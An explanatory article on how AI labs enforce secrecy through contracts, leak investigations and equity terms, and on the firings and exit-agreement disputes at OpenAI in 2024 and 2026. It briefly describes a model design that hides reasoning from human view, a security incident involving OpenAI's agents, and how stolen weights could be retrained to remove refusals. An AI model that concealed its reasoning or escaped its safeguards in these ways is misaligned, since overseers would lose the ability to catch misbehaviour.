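# Leak investigations, confidentiality agreements and internal dissent at AI labs

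## What AI labs keep secret and how they enforce it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Like other technology companies, they keep much of their work secret, using employment contracts, limits on file access, and leak investigations to enforce this. The secrecy is controversial because some of what the labs withhold concerns dangers to people outside the company. An employee who believes a model is unsafe and wants to tell an independent researcher is bound by the same contract as one who wants to sell its design to a competitor. This conflict became public in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, and resurfaced in October 2026, when the company dismissed three more.

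### Four kinds of information

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so a leak could benefit a rival company, a foreign government or a criminal group. RAND, an American research organisation, called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because a thief obtains the product of large investments in data, computing power and research without repeating them. Keeping weights secret harms the public comparatively little. Outside scientists lose the chance to study the model's internal workings, which is a real loss for research, but the public can learn that a model failed a safety test without access to its weights.

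Architectures and training methods are the know-how behind the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, includes in this category the network's design, its training procedures, and the techniques that make a finished model more capable or cheaper to run. Unlike a stolen weight file, which is useful at once, a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but they can apply it to every model they build afterwards. The gains can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Rival labs, and states short of advanced chips, therefore stand to gain most from a leak. Smaller companies and university researchers lose from the secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open whether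 society as a whole loses, calling the question "highly contested".

Methods are also much harder to contain than weights. A lab can keep a weight file on a few guarded servers, while a method may appear in code and slides and be known to dozens of staff. Some of the most valuable ideas take only a few sentences to explain. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak in casual conversation at a party.

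Product and business plans are the most ordinary of a lab's secrets. When xAI sued OpenAI, it claimed internal product roadmaps, performance metrics, vendor pricing and future research directions as trade secrets, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). Competitors and suppliers gain from such information, but the public seldom loses by not having it. A launch date is an exception if the company cuts short its safety tests to meet it. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour in its testing (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

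The interests are different for safety findings, which are the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, records of models misbehaving, known holes in safeguards, and internal arguments over whether to release a model anyway. Users, regulators and any other lab with the same flaw gain from disclosure, while the company risks embarrassment and delay. If the findings stay secret, the people exposed to the danger lose out and may not know it. Some findings do need protection, because a report explaining exactly how to get round a model's safeguards would also show an attacker how to do it.

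### Concerns, trade secrets and confidential information

Contracts rarely follow these divisions, and much of the argument about dissent depends on three terms that companies and their critics use differently. William Saunders defined them in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a commentary on an open letter he had signed in June 2024. He defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it. For example, he warned the Senate that OpenAI might fail to detect dangerous capabilities in future systems, and he could do so without describing how any system worked.

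Saunders uses "trade secrets" to mean information about the workings of internal systems that another organisation could use to replicate them, weakening the company's competitive advantage. The core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, would have qualified before researchers published them. Confidential information is far broader. It covers anything non-public about the company, including trade secrets but also internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they do not care whether their AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would breach a broad confidentiality agreement without revealing anything about the technology.

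The law defines trade secrets more broadly than Saunders does. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li quotes, covers financial and business information if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A product roadmap may qualify even though nobody could rebuild a model from it. xAI went further and asserted that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, which would leave little that an employee could discuss as merely confidential.

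A single document can contain all three. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that a September 2026 article described Astra, a new OpenAI model, as having a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning steps less visible to humans. Suppose an engineer at some lab writes a memo about a similar design. One page explains how the design works, which is a trade secret. Another records what managers knew about the loss of visibility and what they decided, which is confidential but of no use to a rival's engineers. The last page argues that the company is giving up one of its best means of catching a misbehaving model, which is a risk-related concern. If the engineer published only the last page, readers would have little reason to believe it. Adding the page about the managers would make it credible, but an outside expert would probably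 also need part of the technical description to check whether the danger was real.

### The instruments, from hiring to exit

The confidentiality agreement is usually the first secrecy measure a new employee encounters. xAI's complaint against Li describes one in unusual detail, although its account of his conduct is only the company's side. xAI required Li to sign the agreement as a condition of employment, and he did so on 26 February 2024, the day he started. It covered "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company and bound him during and after his employment. He could disclose such information only if his work required it or an xAI officer authorised it. He also agreed that even a threatened breach would cause irreparable injury, a term meant to help xAI get a court order against him.

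Access rules then limit which files, systems and discussions the employee may see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it, as the central defence for training methods. The lower of their five security levels amount to ordinary good practice. At the top two, a lab might put its researchers in isolated facilities and restrict their travel and communication. Compartmentalisation also weakens safety, because a person who sees only one compartment may not see enough to recognise a danger. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), misconduct includes bypassing access controls, mishandling restricted data, using alternative communication channels without authorisation, and making unauthorised disclosures to third parties, including the media. The policy lets employees report to outside authorities without telling the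 company, and the authorities it lists are all public bodies, such as regulators, police and legislators.

Equity also ties employees to the company. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar stakes that vest, meaning employees earn them over time. Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they depend largely on sales that the company arranges or permits. Li sold about $7 million of stock in two transactions that xAI facilitated in the summer of 2025. A company can put pressure on a critic by cancelling the stake or by excluding the critic from every sale. Saunders wrote that OpenAI had threatened to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who would not sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and that it had not clarified whether critics could ever sell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, put nearly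 $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

When a company suspects information has got out, it opens a leak investigation. OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by mid-January 2024, as Futurism noted in *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Investigators may examine system logs, question staff and ask for their devices. They can search for much more than missing files. The authorisation that Li signed for xAI, for example, covered his communications about artificial intelligence in general. A search that broad would also uncover an employee's messages to a journalist or safety researcher.

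Dismissal may follow quickly. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. He said the company told him only orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that had investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's agents (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI answered that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Whichever account is right, a dismissed employee loses access to the documents that could support a concern.

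The last instrument is the paper that a departing employee signs. At xAI this was a termination certificate, in which Li confirmed that he had kept to his agreement and returned all company material. The certificate mostly repeated duties he already had, but an exit agreement can also add new terms. In a release of claims, the employee gives up the right to sue over events during the employment, commonly in return for severance pay or another benefit. Someone who thinks the company fired them for raising a concern may then lose the chance to have a court test the company's stated reason. OpenAI's contracts also routinely barred employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, as Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, complained in a 2024 letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Grassley (2024), a US senator, raised OpenAI's employment, severance, non-disparagement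 and nondisclosure agreements together because he was concerned that they were stifling reports to regulators. Treating them together makes sense, because an employee deciding whether to speak has to consider them all.

### Why employees matter, and why secrecy does

The basic case for dissent is that a lab's staff test and use a model before its release, so they can see failures before any customer or regulator does, including some that never become visible from outside. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the open letter that Saunders signed, argued that labs hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protections work. Companies then had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, according to the letter, so current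 and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. Yet broad confidentiality agreements allowed those employees to take their concerns only to the companies themselves.

Saunders testified that, for long periods, security flaws would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Only an insider could have reported this, and his disclosure gave thieves no technical help. It is one person's account, but it shows that revealing what a company would rather keep private can help security.

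Employees can be wrong, see only part of a decision, or use safety as cover for a grievance. Saunders accepts that some disclosures are improper, such as when an employee ignores a working anonymous channel and posts a rant that includes the company's intellectual property. OpenAI tells staff in its policy that disagreement with a decision does not by itself mean that something has gone wrong. These are good reasons to check what employees report, but that is possible only if the reports reach someone able to judge them.

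Labs also have a safety reason for secrecy, separate from protecting profits. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Someone who steals the weights escapes all of these controls and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. In the same Senate testimony in which he asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, Saunders said that highly capable AI would be a valuable target for foreign adversaries. Stolen methods pose a similar but slower risk, because they help an actor with fewer safeguards build its own capable systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after training, some of them cheap enough for a small team to use on models that anyone can download. In the post announcing its policy, OpenAI (2026) cited its technology's implications for US national security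 as grounds for forbidding current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

This argument is strongest for weights. It is weaker for methods, whose danger depends on who receives them, and it gives almost no support for hiding a failed safety test or the minutes of a meeting. But methods leak mainly through people. The experts whom RAND consulted rated human channels as highly feasible for adversaries at every level of capability, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks. A lab worried about these leaks has a genuine reason to restrict its researchers' conversations with outsiders, including independent experts who could tell them whether a concern is justified.

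## The April 2024 firings at OpenAI

In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the safety of advanced AI, while Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. The story relied on one person with knowledge of the situation. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Hemmadi (2024) asked for comment for *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*.

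The firings came five months after a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, Hetzner (2024) recounted that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, joined other directors in ousting Altman in November 2023, then apologised days later, after Microsoft's chief executive had negotiated Altman's return. Sutskever also jointly led the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Aschenbrenner belonged to that team, and The Information described him as Sutskever's ally.

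The Information could not establish what the two men had leaked. According to Silicon UK, it also reported that the sackings followed an internal investigation. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested a link to Q*, a secret reasoning project that the press had reported on during the November crisis, but its only evidence was that the researchers' specialities fitted the subject. Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov* stated that both had leaked to journalists, but the accusation that Aschenbrenner later described in detail did not involve journalists.

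Izmailov appears to have given no public account of his dismissal, and Aschenbrenner did not mention him when describing his own. Nothing public shows whether OpenAI accused them of sharing the same material. The two are usually named together because one news story reported both firings, which does not mean the cases were alike. Almost everything that follows concerns Aschenbrenner alone.

### The memo to the board

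Aschenbrenner told his side in June 2024, in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The interview was friendly, as the two had known each other since their college years. Aschenbrenner also had an investment fund to promote. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, connects the interview to the launch of the fund, which Aschenbrenner announced at about the same time as a 165-page essay on the future of AI. Still, he volunteered several details that reflect poorly on him, and his account is by far the fullest available.

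His account begins with a memo he wrote in 2023 about OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the most important algorithmic secrets. He shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of people in the leadership, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident at the company, he sent it to a couple of board members.

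Aschenbrenner said it became clear within days that the leadership was very unhappy with him. He understood that the board had been pressing managers about security. HR then gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said the HR representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He admitted that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

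The remark about racism sounds absurd out of context and may have been absurd in context too, but it is related to a real issue. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, pointed out that federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from excluding people from its workforce because of their nationality. A memo about Chinese espionage could cover only passwords and servers, or it could cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues. Aschenbrenner's description suggests the first, but without the text of the memo or the warning, outsiders cannot tell what HR objected to.

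Whatever the memo's tone, sending it to directors was not a leak in the ordinary sense, because the board supervises the company's managers and information about weak security is relevant to that job. Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that OpenAI might object that he had gone outside the chain of command. Patel then answered that the board was there to keep the company to its mission and needed to know such things. A company may reasonably want its staff to try their managers first. By his own account, Aschenbrenner had done so and went to the directors only after an incident that seemed to confirm his fears.

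### The document shared with outsiders

OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking a different document. A couple of months after the company announced the superalignment team, he spent a day brainstorming a document about the preparations, safety work and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across most tasks. He sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He told Patel that sharing safety ideas this way was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time.

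He also said that he had checked the document for anything sensitive before sending it. By his account, the internal version mentioned a future computing cluster, the one secret he recognised, and he removed that reference from the outside copy. A link to some internal slides remained, but nobody outside the company could open it. The way he shared the document looks more careless than secretive, if it was either, because he used an ordinary Google document and his OpenAI email address, which left a record that the company could easily find.

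OpenAI found the document more than six months later. In the spring of 2024, a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a talk that he said quickly became adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and AGI, how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked what he had been doing during the board crisis and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues and told him he was fired. It had searched all his digital records from his time at the company, and he said this search turned up the document.

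The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, took the questions as a sign that OpenAI saw anything short of blind loyalty as a threat. They do go well beyond what an investigator would need to ask to find out who sent a file to whom. The question about government involvement is easier to explain, because OpenAI also objected to Aschenbrenner's conversations with outsiders on that subject. The question about the team's loyalty is the hardest to connect with a leak. Its background was the letter employees circulated during the crisis, calling for Altman's return. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who did not sign. He told Patel he had thought the directors should probably resign, because the staff no longer trusted them, but that the letter should have asked for an independent board. He therefore did not simply support the attempt to remove Altman, though managers may well have thought he did.

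If, as Aschenbrenner's account suggests, investigators found the document only by searching everything he had done, they had not opened the inquiry because of it. They may have been looking for a reason to dismiss a critic. They may equally have begun with another suspicion, since Futurism noted that OpenAI had been leaking to the press for months. Aschenbrenner did not say what prompted the inquiry, and OpenAI has not explained it publicly.

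Aschenbrenner said that when he asked which part of the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He argued that the company had already made its planning horizon public. Hetzner's report confirms that when OpenAI set up the superalignment team in July 2023, it announced the aim of solving superalignment within four years, or by about mid-2027. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* traced the four-year figure to OpenAI's document on preparedness, but in the interview Aschenbrenner attributed it to the superalignment announcement.

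This defence covers only half of the line. A public research goal for 2027 gives readers a good idea of when OpenAI expects very powerful systems, but not whether the company has set deadlines for its own safety preparations. If the line disclosed that it had not, the information was new to outsiders and probably unwelcome to OpenAI, but it would not have helped a rival build a model. Under William Saunders's distinctions, such a line would be confidential but not a trade secret, and it might even count as a concern about risk.

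His claim about normal practice is harder to assess. Colleagues may well have routinely shared drafts with outside researchers without authorisation, and a company that has tolerated a habit can decide to enforce its written rules. The question is then whether OpenAI enforced them against everyone. Aschenbrenner said he had since discussed the firing with a few dozen former colleagues and that all of them thought it was insane. He did not name them, and most of them were presumably friends and sympathisers. But it should be possible to find out whether OpenAI disciplined anyone else for sending safety drafts outside the company in 2023, and no such case has become public.

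By his account, OpenAI also made some smaller charges. It said he had been unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document, only that he had discussed the ideas with some outside researchers. He answered that he had written it in a day, months earlier, and had thought nothing of it. The company also disliked how he engaged on policy, citing his conversations with outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project, along with a private message to a friendly colleague. He believed that OpenAI's norms allowed staff to discuss such high-level questions. An opinion about what governments will do is not company information unless it draws on something internal. If OpenAI did cite these conversations as grounds for dismissal, this part of its case looks least like an effort to protect secrets.

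Several researchers also told Goldman that, at a holiday party, Aschenbrenner had told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many of the specialised chips known as GPUs OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied it through spokespeople, and Goldman reports that it had nothing to do with the dismissal. If the story is true, it was a worse breach than the document, because a competitor would want to know the chip count, but it cannot justify a decision that OpenAI made on other grounds.

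### Where the two accounts conflict

The link between the memo and the document comes from Aschenbrenner's account of what OpenAI told him when it fired him. He first said that the company had made it explicit that the security memo was a major reason for the firing. When Patel asked whether he meant sending it to the board, he clarified that the accusation of leaking was only about the document. He said the memo mattered because it had led to an earlier HR warning, which was why OpenAI fired him this time instead of warning him again.

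The more precise version describes a common employment practice in which a first offence brings a warning and a second brings dismissal. On this account, the document was the immediate cause of the firing, and the memo was the reason the punishment was so severe. But this supports OpenAI's decision only if the memo was a real offence. If the company was wrong to warn an employee for telling directors about weak security, it was also wrong to count that warning against him later.

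OpenAI rejected the connection. Liz Bourgeois, a company spokesperson, said in the article reprinted by The Star that OpenAI appreciated "the concerns Leopold raised while at OpenAI" and that "this did not lead to his separation." She added that OpenAI also wanted to build AGI safely, but did not accept much of what he had said about its work after leaving. According to Goldman, the company also denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner had taken to the board led to his departure, and it disputed his claims about the circumstances of that departure.

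OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for what it said was a leak. He accepts that he sent an internal document to three outsiders, and OpenAI accepts that he had raised security concerns before it fired him.

They disagree about whether those concerns contributed to the dismissal. Bourgeois's wording leaves some room for both accounts to be partly true. A company could appreciate an employee's views on security, punish him for how he delivered them, and believe that the views played no part. But if someone at OpenAI really did say that he was fired instead of warned again because of the earlier warning, then the memo did affect the outcome, and the natural reading of her statement is wrong. In her quoted words, she neither confirms nor denies that HR issued the warning.

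Many of the details come only from Aschenbrenner, including the HR representative's remark, the lawyer's questions, the removal of the reference to the cluster and the explanation he received when he was dismissed. Transformer asked OpenAI for comment on the interview and got no reply. Neither side appears to have published the memo, the written warning or the document, any of which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

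His account has some points in its favour. He gave specific details that OpenAI could have contradicted from its own files, but the company answered publicly only in general terms. His dates are consistent, since a document from about September 2023 would have been more than six months old in April 2024. He was also free to speak because he had turned down the terms OpenAI offered him on leaving. Against this, he wanted to clear his name. Some colleagues remembered him as abrasive, and one current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that his readiness to annoy senior people had been alarming. That fits his story of a company tired of hearing about security equally as well as it fits a company that had grown tired of him for other reasons. He conceded that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him and said it would have been reasonable to part ways openly over their disagreements.

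OpenAI may also have learned from the episode to say less about why it fires people. When the company later fired three more safety researchers, thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong had only made the company look worse.

### The 2023 intrusion and the memo's warning

A month after the interview, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. According to its two anonymous sources, the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

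*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told staff about the hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, since they took the hacker for a private individual and knew of no link to another country's government.

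News reports linked this intrusion to Aschenbrenner's memo. The New York Times wrote that he had sent the memo to the board after the breach and had alluded to the breach on a podcast, while Fortune (2024) wrote that the breach had led him to send the memo. The dates make this link doubtful. Aschenbrenner said that he wrote the memo first and that the major incident came a few weeks later. He also said that OpenAI dismissed him just before his "cliff", the date on which a new employee's first equity vests, which at most technology companies is after a year. If OpenAI followed this practice, he is unlikely to have joined before the spring of 2023, and by then the intrusion was over and the company was telling its staff about it. Patel's transcript now has a footnote here saying that an item previously linked was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but it identifies neither the item nor the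 incident. Aschenbrenner may have been responding to a second security failure that has never become public.

He had warned that foreign actors could steal weights and algorithmic secrets, and the forum breach is good evidence for his concern about secrets, even if it did not prompt the memo. If a private individual could read researchers' discussions of their newest methods, a state intelligence service could presumably have done the same, and might have been harder to detect. The forum was also a written record of the kind of talk that worried RAND's experts.

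The hacker never reached the model weights, so the breach is not evidence about their security. Saunders's later testimony about OpenAI's access controls supports the memo on this point, although he was describing a danger from insiders. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told The New York Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. That is compatible with Aschenbrenner's complaint that managers always told him security was their first priority, then chose something else when it required serious resources.

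It is unclear how much harm a theft would have done at the time. Daniela Amodei, president of the rival lab Anthropic, told The New York Times in 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands, though it might speed up a bad actor later on. On that view, the memo was urgent mainly because of future systems. A company that expects to build far more dangerous models within a few years has good reason to fix its security first, and OpenAI's four-year goal for superalignment implied that it expected to build such models.

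## OpenAI's exit agreements and the dispute of May 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner could describe his dismissal in detail because he had turned down OpenAI's exit terms. Most people who left the company appear to have accepted them, and one of the terms forbade anyone who signed to reveal that the agreement existed. Outsiders learned of the agreement on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, had resigned that week, and people were asking why former employees would not talk about the company. Piper, who had seen the agreement, wrote that they stayed silent because they had promised never to criticise OpenAI and could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they did.

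### The release and its clauses

Equity, which OpenAI granted as shares in its profits called "units", often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. OpenAI's grant papers attached a condition to keeping vested units, though staff tended to assume that these already belonged to them. In a separation letter that Piper later published, OpenAI told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units.

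An employee who read the grant papers on joining had little reason to expect more than the usual promise not to sue, but the agreement OpenAI presented when they left went much further. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published shortly after Piper's reports in an attempt to work out who was still bound by the agreement, reproduces the main clauses. The leaver promised to make no disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date and could cover true statements as well as false ones. The leaver also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and accept liability for all damages that OpenAI might incur from a breach, so one critical blog post could in principle cost them more than they owned.

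People who knew the agreement disagreed about how much it prohibited. The post first described a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on doing anything that might harm the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, objected that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing those relationships. Beth Barnes, who runs research at METR, signed when she left OpenAI and assumed that the agreement could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers later told her that the whole document was probably unenforceable. Whistleblowers also complained to the US securities regulator that such terms broke its rules. But a departing employee without legal advice could hardly count on any of this, and might well stay quiet even if the agreement was unenforceable.

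The secrecy clause made the other terms more effective. Outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction with the company. Current employees could not easily find out what they would have to sign, because the people who knew had promised not to tell them.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to find a lawyer and understand a long contract. In her second report for Vox, published on 22 May, Piper described two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days, even though the separation letter allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative answered that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a reminder that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

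### Why OpenAI did not need to cancel anything

One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in any future tender offer unless he signed. Holders of OpenAI's unlisted equity depended on these company-run sales, and by June 2024 the company had held three in about three years.

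A person whom OpenAI excluded would still own the units, so the company could truthfully say that it had taken nothing away. But to get cash for them, the person would have to wait for OpenAI to list on a stock exchange, or for some other event that might never happen, and would risk the company losing value in the meantime.

Former employees who had signed still had a reason to avoid annoying the company before each sale of their equity. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) quotes exit papers that allowed people to sell only if they complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

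The governing documents of Aestas, the holding company that managed the equity, also let OpenAI reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, and buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" whenever it chose. The risk to former employees from a buy-back depended on who set that value. Some told CNBC that they had to declare to the US tax authority that each grant had a fair market value of $0 when they received it, and asked whether OpenAI could use that figure to take their equity for nothing. The company answered that it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell it back for $0, but this answer did not remove its power to do so.

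The first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) puts the company's duty to develop safe artificial general intelligence ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A source close to OpenAI complained to Piper that documents meant to put that mission first had instead created several ways to retaliate against critics.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the pressure to sign could be. Suppose a departing researcher has vested equity worth $2 million at the last sale price and $200,000 in other savings, and would pay up to $100,000 to keep her right to criticise the company. If refusing to sign put her equity at risk, she could lose 20 times that amount.

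- If OpenAI threatens to cancel the equity and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $1.2 million.
- If OpenAI threatens only to exclude her from tender offers, she keeps the units. Suppose she sees a 50% chance of eventually selling them for $2 million after a stock market listing and a 50% chance of getting nothing. Refusing then has an expected cost of $1 million, even before she considers the years of waiting.
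- If she has an ordinary severance deal worth three months' pay on a salary of $300,000, refusing costs her $75,000.

She would turn down the severance and speak, but she would sign in the other two cases. The averages also understate the pressure on her, because about 90% of her wealth is at stake and most people would pay extra to avoid such a gamble. Her warning might be worth far more than $1 million to the public, but the public does not pay her for it. Whether real employees reason this way is a question for the research on equity and silence.

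### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he did not sign the exit agreement. He found the equity hard to value but estimated that it would have made up at least 85% of his family's total wealth. AIWI's figure of nearly $2 million is a rough guide to its value.

Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he admitted that he did not yet know what he wanted to say and that media attention scared him a little. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied after his refusal, but he kept the right to express negative opinions of the company, argue from public facts, and tell people about the choice OpenAI had given him.

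Piper initially reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender the money. OpenAI then said it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. If that is correct, he never lost his units, but he believed he would when he made his decision. Others may also have refused. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists three other former employees who were free of the agreement, either because they had not signed it or because OpenAI had not offered it.

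### The reversal

OpenAI did not reply to Piper before she published her first report. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman apologised on X the next day, 18 May. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but conceded that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote that the provision should never have been there and that he was embarrassed: "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said the company had been revising the paperwork for about a month.

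Piper's second report made that claim harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff in a message leaked to her that the provision dated from 2019. He said his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay. But Kwon and Diane Yoon, then head of personnel, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement itself. Altman had signed the Aestas documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page Piper checked were his.

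These signatures show that the executives were responsible for the terms, but not exactly what each of them knew. Altman may not have read every clause, since chief executives routinely sign long documents that lawyers prepare. He could have approved the power to cancel equity without knowing that staff were using it to extract promises of silence. But the power was unusual enough that someone must have asked for it, and OpenAI did not answer directly when Piper asked how it had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the threat appeared in a letter addressed to employees rather than deep in a corporate agreement.

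On 22 May, OpenAI told current staff that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and it wrote to former employees the next day. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company was releasing a majority of them from the clauses. It also assured them that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kwon apologised for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us."

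### What the release memo left in place

OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The exception has some logic, because OpenAI could not simply cancel an exchange of promises and expect the employee to remain protected. But senior people are the most likely to have the bargaining power to obtain such an agreement, and they may also know the most about how the company made its decisions. OpenAI did not publish a list of the people still bound by these agreements.

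The legal effect of the release was also uncertain. OpenAI told Barnes by email that it would release her from the non-disparagement provision and the non-solicitation provision, a promise not to lure away its staff. It said only that it did "not intend to enforce" such provisions in other documents she had signed. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement required both sides to sign any change. An email about a company's intentions gives less protection than a signed amendment, although a company that tried to enforce a provision it had publicly disowned would look very bad and might well lose in court.

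Not everyone received the same wording. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 got an email that lifted the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms but did not mention the secrecy clause. He could now criticise OpenAI but apparently could not reveal that he had promised not to, so he wrote back and obtained permission. At least some people who left after OpenAI began granting equity in 2019 received a broader statement that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

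*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated, from an incomplete list of former staff, that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement. When the post appeared, only five had publicly reported being released from it. People may stay quiet for many reasons, so outsiders could not easily tell from this small number how many OpenAI had released. The post proposed that people free of the agreement say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more informative. This mattered especially for former employees who now tested AI models or advised governments, since the public might rely on them for an independent opinion of OpenAI.

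Ordinary confidentiality duties remained in force for everyone, and Barnes considered them a more important restriction than the non-disparagement clause. A former employee who criticises OpenAI based on something they saw inside the company may breach a non-disclosure agreement even if they never promised not to disparage it. The non-disparagement clause matters mainly for opinions and for criticism based on public information. After May 2024, a former OpenAI researcher could call the company reckless, but could not necessarily publish the internal test result that had led them to think so. Barnes also mentioned informal pressures, such as a lab becoming less willing to collaborate on research with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

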